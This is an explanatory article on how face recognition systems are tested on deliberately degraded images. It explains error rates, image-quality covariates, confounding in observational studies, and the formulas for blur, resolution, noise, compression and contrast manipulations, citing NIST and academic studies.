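# Testing face recognition on deliberately degraded images: method and validity

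## How does face recognition work, and what is image quality?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search custody photographs. The best current software can handle many image defects but still makes mistakes on very poor images, and developers and buyers want to know which defects matter and how much. A common way to find out is a controlled degradation experiment. A researcher takes good photographs, worsens them in only one known way, such as by adding increasing amounts of blur, and counts how many extra mistakes the software makes.

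### From photograph to score

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from developers around the world. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the field, NIST's Grother (2026) presents the process as a short sequence of steps, from detection and alignment to a list of numbers, a score and a threshold.

A face recognition system first uses a detector to find the face in an image and put a box around it. If the detector finds no usable face, the process stops, and the share of images that end this way is the rejection rate. Otherwise, alignment software locates a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates, scales and crops the image so that these points fall in standard positions. Many research models take a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, and this fixed size affects any experiment on resolution.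 Faces 600 and 200 pixels wide are both shrunk to 112, so much of the difference between them disappears before the recognition step. A face 25 pixels wide has to be enlarged, which adds pixels but no detail.

Poor images can cause errors as early as face detection and alignment. In their survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images*, Li, Flynn and colleagues (2018) noted that the detectors of the time gave excellent results on faces typically larger than 20 by 20 pixels. They expected most landmark finders, which had been trained on clear faces, to fail on poor ones. So when blur raises recognition errors, the cause may be a crooked crop as well as lost detail.

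A deep neural network next turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512 of them) that stands for the face. No single number means anything like "length of nose". Training pushes the network to give similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most research systems compute their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

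cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vector lengths. Scores range from −1 to 1. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6.

Commercial products score pairs of images on their own scales. Grother shows two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave the pair a score of 6803.72, and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave it 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high. A score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores the same software gives to other pairs.

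In the last step, the system compares the score with the decision threshold and declares a match if the score is at or above it. The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy.

### Verification, search and their errors

In one-to-one verification, the system compares a new image, the probe, with one enrolled image, such as the photograph on an identity card. In one-to-many search, it compares the probe with a gallery of enrolled images and ranks the people in it by score.

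A search can run with or without a threshold. Police investigators often want a fixed number of candidates however low the scores, and a human then reviews them. An unattended system returns only candidates above the threshold. *Drivers for Development and Use of Face Image Quality Assessment Algorithms* (Grother, 2021) gives figures for searches with border-crossing webcam images against 1.6 million visa portraits. One algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.17% of searches. The failure rate rose to 0.50% when the right person also had to score above a strict threshold. So in about one search in 300, the algorithm ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold.

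Researchers measure errors with four rates, two for each task. A comparison is mated if both images show the same person and non-mated if they show different people. Suppose a laboratory sets a threshold of 0.40 and compares 1,000 mated pairs and 1,000,000 non-mated pairs. Twenty mated pairs score below 0.40, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 2%. One hundred non-mated pairs score 0.40 or more, so the false match rate (FMR) is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

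The laboratory now enrols 1,000 people in a gallery, with one photograph each, and keeps the same threshold. It runs 200 searches for people who are in the gallery, and four fail to return the right person, so the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is 2%. It also runs 200 searches for people who are not in the gallery. Each search makes 1,000 comparisons, and each comparison has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false match. If those chances are independent, the probability that a search returns anyone is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. About 19 of the 200 searches would then return a stranger, and that share is the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

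A threshold that looks safe for verification can therefore be far too loose for search. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses the notation FPIR(N, T) and FNIR(N, R, T) for search errors. Both rates depend on the number of people enrolled, N, and the threshold, T, and FNIR also depends on R, the number of candidates that someone examines.

All four rates depend on two distributions of scores, one from mated comparisons and one from non-mated comparisons. On a plot of many comparisons, each distribution forms a hump, and the non-mated hump sits at lower scores. The threshold is a vertical line across the plot. Mated scores to its left are misses, and non-mated scores to its right are false matches. Moving the line to the right removes false matches and adds misses. NIST notes that a high enough threshold drives the false positive rates towards 0 and the false negative rates towards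 1.

Mated and non-mated scores can be well separated in real tests. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 police images. Mated scores ranged from 3981 to 18922, while the highest score in each non-mated search ranged from 1077 to 3051. The laboratory left out comparisons for one pair of identical twins, who scored in the mated range. Any threshold in the gap between the two ranges gave no errors, and errors appeared only when the laboratory moved the threshold well to either side.

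| Threshold | Enrolled people missed (FNIR) | Searches for unenrolled people that returned a match (FPIR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 0% | 5% |
| 2343 | 0% | 1% |
| 3500 | 0% | 0% |
| 6040 | 1% | 0% |
| 7727 | 5% | 0% |
| 8640 | 10% | 0% |

The probes were good photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Volunteers posed for them, and the photographer retook any phone picture that came out blurred. The perfect result was obtained with images of this kind. The National Physical Laboratory warns that both score ranges can change with image quality, so an operator may need a different threshold for different images. Most experiments in this field measure how a known defect shifts the two score ranges, and the results depend heavily on where the threshold is held as they shift.

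The way a laboratory counts rejected images also affects the measured error rates. In the British test, an image that yielded no usable face counted as a search that returned nobody. That is a miss if the person is enrolled but a correct result if they are not, so an image can be too poor to cause a false match.

### Image-quality covariates

A covariate is a variable that researchers record alongside an outcome because it may help explain it. An image-quality covariate is a measurable property of an image, such as blur or resolution, that may change recognition errors. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions, such as pose, lighting, expression, resolution and blur, within which recognition succeeds. This range has become wide. Grother searched for himself in a gallery of 12 million people whose only image of him was a portrait from 2004. Searches with several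 photographs, including a full profile, ranked him first with a high score. He still lists very poor image quality as a cause of error, along with long-term ageing, childhood and injury.

Only some properties of a photograph qualify as covariates of this kind. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality Assessment* (2024), a specification for software that detects defects in face images, requires that a property affect recognition outcomes, be measurable from the image alone and have a numerical definition. Resolution meets the first requirement, and the angle of the head meets the second. The angle of the shoulders is excluded because it does not affect recognition, and exposure time because it cannot be measured from the image.

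Many specifications use the number of pixels between the eyes as a stand-in for resolution. A low count guarantees low resolution, but an image with a high count can still lack detail if, for example, the lens was out of focus or software enlarged a small picture. NIST shows four images with the same distance between the eyes and very different amounts of detail. One study may use "resolution" to mean pixel count, while another may use it to mean the finest visible detail.

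NIST divides the covariates into two groups. Subject factors include the direction of the head, expression, sunglasses and masks. Imaging factors come from the camera and its surroundings, and include focus, exposure, lighting, resolution and compression. NIST separates them for a practical reason. If someone has turned away or closed their eyes, Grother explains, the system can usually detect it, tell them and take another picture, but a badly focused lens or excessive compression affects everyone who passes until somebody changes the system.

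Some defects fit both groups. NIST attributes motion blur to the subject, because people move, while the draft international standard that it reproduces attributes it to the capture device. Both classifications are reasonable, since an operator can prevent the blur by asking the person to stand still or by shortening the exposure and adding light. Head angle can also depend on either the person or the camera, because a camera at a fixed height views short people from above even if they pose correctly. The division also roughly separates defects that are easy to imitate in an experiment from those that are hard. A few lines of code can blur or compress a finished photograph, but turning the head in it requires inventing parts of the face that the camera never recorded.

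### Quality for people and quality for a matcher

"Quality" can mean how good an image looks to a person or how useful it is to a matcher, the software that compares images. The same image can be good in one sense and poor in the other. NIST uses the second meaning. Its unified quality score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher value should mean that the image is more likely to match an earlier photograph of the same person.

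*ViT-FIQA* (2025) points out that an image can have high perceived quality but be poorly suited to recognition because something covers the face or the head is at an extreme angle. General-purpose measures of image quality, which are modelled on human perception, correlate only weakly with recognition success, according to *A Lightweight Ensemble-Based Face Image Quality Assessment Method with Correlation-Aware Loss* (2025).

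The mismatch also shows up in surveillance pictures. For *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 5,004 face images from three models of surveillance camera, indoors, outdoors and through car windows, by day and by night. They recruited 100 people to rate the images from 1 to 5 for noise, sharpness, colour, contrast, fidelity (whether the face looked real or had invented detail in it) and overall quality. They then compared how various automatic methods and the human ratings of overall quality ranked the images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best method built to imitate human judgement scored 0.94. Two methods built to predict usefulness for recognition scored 0.47 and 0.59, the latter after retraining on the new dataset.

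Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of modern recognition systems, which can often match a face that looks bad to a person. The opposite could also happen, where a face looks good to a person but is hard to match. Their cameras automatically enhanced faces in poor conditions, and enhancement can make a picture more pleasing while altering the details that identify someone. The study compared quality scores with ratings but did not measure a matcher's errors, so some of the disagreement may come from quality scores that predict usefulness badly. It is good evidence that the two kinds of score measure different things, but weaker evidence about which surveillance images a matcher would get wrong.

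Experimenters who degrade images therefore cannot judge the strength of a defect by eye and have to measure it from the scores. A blur that ruins a portrait for a human viewer may hardly change the embedding, and a change that a viewer barely notices may shift it a lot.

Li and colleagues name four main processes that produce poor images outside the laboratory: blur, low resolution, artefacts from compression or video scanning, and noise, for example from dim light. A native low-quality image, one that was poor when the camera took it, can contain all four at once, often with a turned head and bad lighting as well. Researchers who degrade images artificially usually simulate one process at a time. If errors rise when they change that one factor, it is unclear how far the result applies to native low-quality images.

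## Why degrade good images instead of studying naturally poor ones?

Naturally poor images are plentiful, but they usually have several defects at once. If a system misses more of the blurred photographs in an existing collection than the sharp ones, the cause may be the blur, the darkness, the distance or the pose. Researchers cannot vary one quality factor on its own in such a collection, so they cannot attribute a change in performance to a single cause. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for degrading images artificially in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*.

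### A worked example of confounding

Suppose a system misses 10% of mated comparisons when the probe is dark and 1% when it is well lit, and blur makes no difference at all. Suppose also that 80% of the blurred probes are dark but only 20% of the sharp ones, perhaps because a camera needs a longer exposure in dim light and people move during it. The miss rates are then:

blurred probes: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

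sharp probes: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The system misses almost three times as many blurred probes as sharp ones, even though blur has no effect. Darkness is a confounder here because it affects the errors and also tends to accompany blur. Collecting more images would only measure the same misleading gap more precisely. An operator who trusted the comparison might buy better lenses instead of adding a lamp at the entrance.

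### The matched pair

A controlled degradation experiment avoids the problem by comparing each image with an altered copy of itself. If a researcher uses software to blur the sharp probes from the example, 20% of the blurred copies are dark, the same share as in the originals. The system misses 2.8% of both the originals and the copies, so the researcher correctly concludes that blur has no effect.

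Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, used this design for verification. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs from the web, half of them mated (two photographs of the same person), and degraded only one photograph in each pair. The photographs varied a good deal in pose, lighting and expression, but the degradation did not change any of these. Pangelinan and colleagues applied the same idea to searches. They took one portrait of each of 2,123 people from a collection of police-style photographs and searched with four versions of it: the original, a blurred copy and copies at two reduced resolutions. The gallery stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the change to the probe.

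The quantity that such an experiment estimates has a simple definition. For image pair *i*, let *e*ᵢ(0) be 1 if the system makes an error on the original pair and 0 if it does not. Let *e*ᵢ(1) be the same thing after the operation, with the threshold unchanged. Over *n* pairs, the estimated effect is

effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [*e*ᵢ(1) − *e*ᵢ(0)]

The effect of degradation is the change in FNMR for mated pairs and the change in FMR for non-mated pairs. Suppose a system misses 20 of 1,000 mated pairs before blurring. After blurring, it misses 35 pairs that it used to match and matches 5 that it used to miss, because the blur pushed their scores over the threshold. The effect is (35 − 5)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, and FNMR rises from 2% to 5%. Testing the same pairs before and after blurring also makes the estimate more precise. If the 1,000 pairs are independent, the standard error (the typical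 size of the sampling error) is about 0.6 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 pairs and the same two miss rates, it would be about 0.8 points.

Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that nobody can compute it exactly from a natural collection, because the collection lacks a second version of each image that differs in only one respect. Software can create that second version when the difference is blur.

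The average effect depends on the image pairs tested. If blur is harmless in good light but harmful in the dark, an experiment on studio portraits will find no effect, which is correct for those portraits but not for images taken in the dark. Digital degradation is easy to apply and repeat, at any strength and on as many images as the researcher has. Its main drawback is that the experiment measures the effect of a software operation, which may poorly reproduce what a bad lens or a moving head does to a picture.

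### Observational studies

In the 2000s a group from Colorado State University and NIST tried to separate the causes by statistics instead of by experiment. They used a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that predicts the probability *p* that a system correctly verifies a person:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × focus + *b*₂ × face size + … + *u*(person)

Each coefficient *b* is the change in the log-odds of success when its covariate rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The same person appears in many pairs, so the outcomes of those pairs are not independent. The term *u* accounts for this by allowing some people to be easier to recognise than others.

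The group applied the model to the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US test programme of the mid-2000s. Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study* lists 351 people, 128 image pairs for each and three algorithms, which gave 134,760 outcomes after a few faulty records were removed. The covariates included gender, age, expression, resolution and focus. *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2009) reported that verification rates varied more with the covariates than between the two best algorithms. But almost no covariate affected all three algorithms in the same way and to the same degree, so researchers could not assume that a result about focus for one algorithm would hold for another.

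Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2008), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 Experiment 4 Covariate Study*, analysed 110,514 comparisons for 345 people from NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2006 (FRVT 2006). Each compared a photograph taken in a hallway or outdoors with a controlled portrait. The researchers estimated focus by edge density, which adds up the strength of the edges inside an ellipse around the face. Photographs with low edge density did better, which taken literally meant that out-of-focus pictures were easier to recognise. The researchers were suspicious of this result and asked whether the cause was really image quality, something in the environment or a quirk of the algorithms. In a fuller analysis of three algorithms, Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2010), in *FRVT 2006*, gave an example in which edge density changed the estimated probability of verification from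 about 0.15 to 0.85, though the effect was not consistent across algorithms and settings.

The explanation turned out to be lighting. Strong sun from one side casts hard shadows across a face, which add edges to the image. In *Quantifying How Lighting and Focus Affect Face Recognition Performance* (2010), Beveridge, Bolme and colleagues built a measure of how far the light came from the side and a better measure of focus. They added these to a baseline model that included gender, race, face size and glasses, and checked how well each version predicted which comparisons would succeed. When the model left out lighting, comparisons were more likely to succeed with better focus and less likely to succeed with higher edge density. Both effects nearly disappeared once lighting was included. The estimated probability of verification was about 0.95 with frontal light and about 0.65 with the strongest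 side light.

This closely resembles the invented example above, except that it happened to experienced researchers with a large dataset. It also shows that researchers can correct observational findings when they suspect the right confounder and find a way to measure it. The finding on focus applies only to the amounts of defocus in those photographs and to the algorithms of 2006. Grm and colleagues, who could blur images as heavily as they liked, found that high levels of blur harmed the performance of all four neural networks they tested.

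*Covariates & Quality Measures*, by Draper, Beveridge and colleagues, reports that the best predictor of the recognition rate in FRVT 2006 was the date of the photograph. The camera crew set up once a day, so the date fixed the place, the background and roughly the time of day, and with them much of the lighting. The date has no plausible effect of its own on face recognition, so even an excellent predictor can give no guidance on what to fix.

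*A Meta-Analysis of Face Recognition Covariates* (Lui, Bolme and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 studies from the previous 12 years. Several studies had reported on each of six covariates: age, time between photographs, gender, expression, resolution and race. The studies almost all agreed that older people were easier to recognise and that performance began to fall once the photographs were more than a year apart. They all agreed that a change of expression made recognition worse. Higher resolution helped many of the newer algorithms. Gender had no consistent effect, and there was no clear conclusion about race. Draper and colleagues, who describe the same meta-analysis, count ten studies of resolution and six of race. They say that all six confounded race with sampling, because white people made up most of the training and test data.

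Of those six covariates, only resolution is an imaging factor. There were too few comparable studies of blur, noise and compression to include them. All this work also predates the deep networks in use now, so its numbers are out of date, but the confounding it ran into remains a problem.

### What regression adjustment can and cannot repair

In the worked example, an analyst who recorded the lighting could compare blurred with sharp probes separately for dark and well-lit images. The miss rate would be 10% for both blurred and sharp probes in the dark group and 1% for both in the well-lit group, so the false effect of blur would disappear. Regression does much the same with many covariates at once.

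Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions for reading a regression coefficient as a causal effect. The model must fit the real relationship, and a straight line fits poorly if blur is harmless up to some strength and severely harmful beyond it. The model must also include every relevant confounder and leave out anything that the factor being studied influences. The last condition is easy to break in face recognition. If blur makes the software misplace the eyes, and the resulting crooked crop causes a missed match, an analyst who adjusts for eye-placement error removes part of blur's effect from the estimate.

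Adjusting for a badly measured confounder can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose the lighting label in the example is wrong for one image in five, at random. Among the probes labelled "dark", the system misses 9.5% of the blurred ones and 5.5% of the sharp ones. Among those labelled "well lit", it misses 5.5% of the blurred ones and 1.5% of the sharp ones. After adjusting for lighting, the analyst still finds that blur adds 4 percentage points of misses. The unadjusted gap was 5.4 points, and the true effect is zero.

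Adjustment also needs examples of every combination. If every blurred photograph in a collection is also dark, no calculation can separate the effects of blur and darkness. Balakrishnan and colleagues faced a similar problem with gender classifiers, programs that guess whether a face is male or female. A well-known test set of parliamentarians' portraits contained few men with long hair and few light-skinned women with short hair, and its results suggested that the classifiers were biased by skin colour as well as gender. The researchers then generated artificial faces, varying skin colour, hair length and gender separately. Skin colour no longer had a consistent effect, but gender, hair length, age and facial hair mattered. Unlike a blur filter, their method could change features unintentionally. At first, shortening the hair also made the generated faces look more masculine, and the team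 needed people to rate every image to check what had changed.

Deep networks and much larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran five deep networks on 140,739 images and video frames of 3,531 people, which gave 47.4 million comparisons. They grouped the comparisons by seven covariates, including head angle, age, gender, skin tone and whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors, and compared the groups' error curves.

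Accuracy fell quickly once the sideways angles of the two heads differed by more than 30 degrees. Two heads turned equally far have no difference in angle, but much of each face is still hidden, so Lu and colleagues split the pairs with the most similar angles again by how far both heads were turned. They found a large drop beyond 30 degrees there too. This careful approach needs a huge dataset because every split leaves fewer images in each group. Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Men were easier to verify than women overall, but the order reversed for older people and for darker skin. Lu and colleagues suggest long hair and make-up as possible reasons for the overall gap, but grouping by gender cannot confirm this. Outdoor pictures were harder than indoor ones, but Lu and colleagues connect the setting with lighting, resolution and blur, so the comparison does not settle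 how image quality affects accuracy.

The great advantage of observational studies is that they use real images, with the defects that cameras actually produce in the combinations in which they occur. Such studies are therefore the right way to measure how often a system fails at a given entrance. But to identify which defect caused the failures, the analyst has to rely on having thought of, and measured, everything else that could have caused them.

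### Changing the scene and photographing people again

A third design uses real photographs but still controls what degrades them. The researcher photographs a person, changes one thing about the camera or the scene, and photographs the same person again. The change might be turning the focus ring, moving a lamp to one side or increasing the distance by a few metres.

The Carnegie Mellon Pose, Illumination and Expression (PIE) database is the classic case. It varies pose and lighting systematically for 68 people, with 24 lighting variants per person. Beveridge, Bolme and colleagues used these pictures to build the lighting measure that solved the edge-density puzzle. They averaged all 68 faces under each variant, which blurred out individual identity and left the pattern of light.

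Physical variation captures effects that a simple filter leaves out, such as the real behaviour of a lens and the camera's own processing. But the two photographs match less closely than they would with software. People blink, shift their heads and change expression between shots, so a careful experimenter also takes repeat photographs under unchanged conditions to measure how much the scores vary anyway. If someone dims the room, an automatic camera may also lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal, which adds motion blur or noise. The experiment then measures the effect of dimming the room for that camera, which is useful to its owner but is not the effect of darkness alone. Changing the location alters even more, because the light and background change with it. *Predicting Face Recognition* (2017) reports that performance on handheld video varied substantially from place to place.

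Samples are also small, because every condition needs volunteers, equipment and time. With 68 people, one mated comparison each and a true miss rate of 1%, the expected number of misses is less than one, and a doubling of the miss rate would be almost impossible to detect. Lu and colleagues criticise the size of PIE partly for this reason, and regard pictures from such constrained settings as less applicable in practice. Work on lighting supports this view. After the release of PIE and a similar Yale database, researchers greatly reduced the errors due to lighting direction, and many algorithms supposedly compensated for it. Yet the leading algorithms of 2006 still did much worse on hallway and outdoor photographs when the light came from the side.

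## How is a controlled degradation experiment built?

Two laboratories can both report how "contrast" affects face recognition after altering their images in quite different ways. They may differ in which photographs they start from, what operation they apply and how strongly, at what point in the recognition process they apply it, whether they degrade one or both images of a pair, how often they repeat the run, and which results they leave out.

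### Choosing the photographs

The starting images should be as free as possible of the defect under study, because a defect already in the image combines with the added one. Two Gaussian blurs of strengths σ₁ and σ₂ (the formula comes below) have a joint strength of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Adding a blur of 4 pixels to a perfectly sharp portrait gives a blur of 4, but if the lens had already blurred the portrait by 3 pixels, the result is 5. If the original portraits vary in sharpness, a single setting therefore produces a range of actual blurs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023), a NIST test of software that detects defects in face photographs, used police portraits with no significant blur or compression damage for its blur tests.

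Each person also needs at least two photographs, one for the probe and one for the gallery. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) used each person's most recent police-style portrait as the probe and put the older ones in the gallery. Pangelinan and colleagues chose their probes the same way.

A controlled experiment compares the degraded image with a second photograph of the same person, not with its own original. Two photographs of one person normally differ in expression, lighting, head angle and age, and these differences lower the score before any degradation is added. *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (Karahan, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with one person's probe and gallery image. With no noise added, their cosine similarity was 0.79,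 0.61 and 0.78 in three networks, whereas comparing the probe with itself would have given 1 in all three. Heavy noise on the probe lowered the similarity between the two photographs to 0.22, 0.13 and 0.18.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40, two different photographs of a person score 0.65, and blur lowers the score by 0.30. The blurred probe then scores 0.35 against the other photograph, which is a miss, but 0.70 against its own original, which is well above the threshold. An experiment that compares degraded images with their own originals would therefore show no harm from this blur. It understates misses because it removes the ordinary variation between photographs of the same person. False matches are not affected in this way, because the images in a non-mated comparison always come from different people.

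Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, searched for degraded computer-generated faces in a gallery that held the undegraded originals, so this problem applies to their miss rates. The problem is hard to avoid with generated faces because each exists in only one picture, and a generator that makes a second one may change the person's apparent identity along with the expression. Comparing a degraded copy with its original measures how far a degradation moves the embedding, but it cannot estimate how often a system would miss someone.

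### Blur and lower resolution

A digital image stores each pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), or as three such numbers if the image is in colour. In the formulas below, *f*(*x*, *y*) is the original value in column *x* and row *y*, and *g*(*x*, *y*) is the value after the operation.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × *f*(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*), where *w*(*i*, *j*) = exp(−(*i*² + *j*²) / (2σ²)) / *Z*

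The weights shrink with distance from the centre, and *Z* makes them add up to 1. The standard deviation σ, in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. In theory the weights never reach zero, so the software has to cut them off somewhere. For σ = 2, Grm and colleagues averaged over a window 9 pixels wide, and Karahan and colleagues over one 7 pixels wide. The cutoff reduces the actual standard deviation along each axis to about 1.85 pixels in the first case and 1.64 in the second, so the narrower window blurs less.

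Researchers often use Gaussian blur to simulate poor focus, but an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into something closer to an even disc. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 30 kinds of degradation and appearance change, simulates defocus using discs with radii of 3 to 10 pixels.

The simplest form of motion blur averages *s* pixels along a line. For horizontal movement,

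*g*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*s*) × Σ *f*(*x* + *k*, *y*), with *k* from −(*s* − 1)/2 to (*s* − 1)/2

Cuellar and colleagues used this version and kept the blur horizontal throughout. Horizontal blur smears vertical edges, such as the sides of the nose, but largely preserves horizontal ones, such as the line between the lips. Its effect may therefore differ from that of a nodding head or a shaking camera.

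To lower the resolution, researchers usually shrink the image and enlarge it again. Shrinking by a factor *r* can be done by averaging blocks of *r* by *r* pixels:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*r*²) × Σ *f*(*ru* + *i*, *rv* + *j*), with *i* and *j* from 0 to *r* − 1

The simplest way to enlarge the result is nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each small pixel into a whole block:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(⌊*x*/*r*⌋, ⌊*y*/*r*⌋)

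The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Suppose a row of eight pixels brightens from 10 to 80 in steps of 10. Shrinking it by a factor of four gives 25 and 65. Nearest-neighbour enlargement then repeats each value four times, creating a jump of 40 in the middle where the original rose by only 10. The operation has therefore added an edge as well as removing detail. Linear or bicubic interpolation, which draws a line or a smooth curve between the known values, avoids most of this effect.

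Cuellar and colleagues used nearest-neighbour enlargement to keep the blocky look that people associate with poor footage. The block edges may therefore cause part of any drop in recognition. Yang and colleagues made the images for their "resolution" test by Gaussian blur alone, so the number of pixels stayed the same. All these methods remove fine detail, but they leave different artefacts, and none of them fully imitates an image of a distant face. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) points out that interpolation does not reproduce the blur, noise and compression of a real camera.

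### Noise and compression

Additive Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by a random amount:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = clip(*f*(*x*, *y*) + σ × *z*)

Here *z* is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. "Clip" turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 255 into 255. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a pixel black with probability *p*/2 and white with probability *p*/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

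Clipping has a large effect only when the noise is strong. Grm and colleagues went up to σ = 200. At that strength, a mid-grey pixel of 128 becomes pure black or pure white about 52% of the time, so the result looks rather like salt-and-pepper noise. Clipping also raises a dark pixel of 20 to about 78 on average and lowers a bright one of 235 to about 177. This more than halves the average difference between them, so an experiment on strong noise also tests reduced contrast.

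Karahan and colleagues normalised the noisy values to the range from 0 to 255. If they rescaled the values linearly instead of clipping them, an image with noisy values from −45 to 300 would lose about a quarter of its contrast everywhere, and a single extreme pixel could determine the size of the loss.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients. One gives the block's average, and the other 63 give the strength of patterns from coarse to fine. The compression then rounds each coefficient *F* to a multiple of a step size *Q*:

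*F*′(*u*, *v*) = *Q*(*u*, *v*) × round(*F*(*u*, *v*) / *Q*(*u*, *v*))

With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 is rounded to 40, a small error. With a step of 80 it is rounded to 0, and the pattern it represents disappears from the block. Lower quality settings use larger steps. Grm and colleagues explain that at the lowest setting only the average of each block survives, so the block becomes a single colour, which amounts to shrinking the image by a factor of eight. A compression test at that setting is therefore a resolution test with added block edges.

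### Brightness, contrast and exposure

Brightness tests use either of two formulas, and contrast tests use a third:

brightness by multiplication: *g* = clip(*b* × *f*)

brightness by addition: *g* = clip(*f* + *b*)

contrast: *g* = clip(*c* × (*f* − *m*) + *m*)

In the contrast formula, *c* is the factor and *m* is the pixel value that does not change. The choice of *m* is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher halves the contrast of a three-pixel image with values 60, 100 and 140.

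| Value that stays fixed (*m*) | Pixels afterwards | Mean afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain multiplication) | 30, 50, 70 | 50 |
| 128 (middle of the range) | 94, 114, 134 | 114 |
| 100 (the image's own mean) | 80, 100, 120 | 100 |

The gap between the darkest and the brightest pixel falls from 80 to 40 in every row. The first version also halves the image's brightness and the second increases it, so only the third changes contrast without changing the mean brightness.

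Published studies define a contrast change differently. Karahan and colleagues and Cuellar and colleagues simply multiplied the pixel values, while Grm and colleagues kept the middle of the range fixed and called plain multiplication a brightness change. Comparing their contrast results therefore partly means comparing dim pictures with flat ones.

This is a problem of construct validity, which concerns whether a manipulation represents the factor it is named after. A contrast experiment based on plain multiplication can have excellent internal validity, because the operation certainly caused any rise in errors, but it cannot show whether lost contrast or lost brightness was responsible. A control condition can help separate the two. Subtracting 50 from each of the three pixels gives 10, 50 and 90, which is as dark as the multiplied version but keeps the full contrast. If recognition stays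 accurate on these images but fails on the multiplied ones, darkness alone is probably not the cause.

Exposure tests change several things on purpose. Yang and colleagues simulated underexposure by lowering an image program's brightness setting and raising its contrast setting by the same amount, and overexposure by raising both. Sarıtaş and Ekenel (2024), in *Analyzing the Effect of Combined Degradations on Face Recognition*, used a curve:

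*g* = 255 × [1 − (1 − *f*/255)^γ]

Values of γ above 1 brighten the image and values below 1 darken it. Black and white do not change, so nothing has to be clipped.

Clipping permanently destroys detail. Multiplying pixel values of 60, 100 and 140 by 3 gives 180, 300 and 420, which clipping turns into 180, 255 and 255. No later processing can recover the difference between the last two. The γ curve is gentler at moderate settings, but at Sarıtaş and Ekenel's strongest setting, γ = 8, the same three pixels become 225, 250 and 255 after rounding, and the difference between the brighter two shrinks from 40 to 5. For strong settings, it is useful to report the share of face pixels that have reached 0 or 255.

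### Severity needs a scale

A blur of "4 pixels" means little until one knows how large the face is. Suppose the eyes are 100 pixels apart in a photograph, and the software shrinks the face to a crop with 35 pixels between the eyes, a typical spacing in a 112-pixel crop. The blur shrinks with the face:

blur in the crop = 4 × 35/100 = 1.4 pixels

Blur is better stated as a share of the distance between the eyes than in pixels, because the same pixel setting has less effect on a larger photograph. A 4-pixel blur is 4% of that distance in a photograph with 100 pixels between the eyes, but only 1% in one with 400. When the larger photograph is shrunk to the crop that the network receives, only 0.35 pixels of blur remain, which would hardly affect the network's output.

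Yang and colleagues used test images with about 15 to 600 pixels between the eyes and blurred them with a σ of 0 to 7 pixels. The strongest blur was therefore about 47% of the eye distance on the smallest faces and about 1% on the largest. Mixing face sizes this way adds scatter but is tolerable for their purpose, which was to test whether a program's resolution score falls as blur increases. In a recognition experiment, it would group negligible and severe blurs under the same σ.

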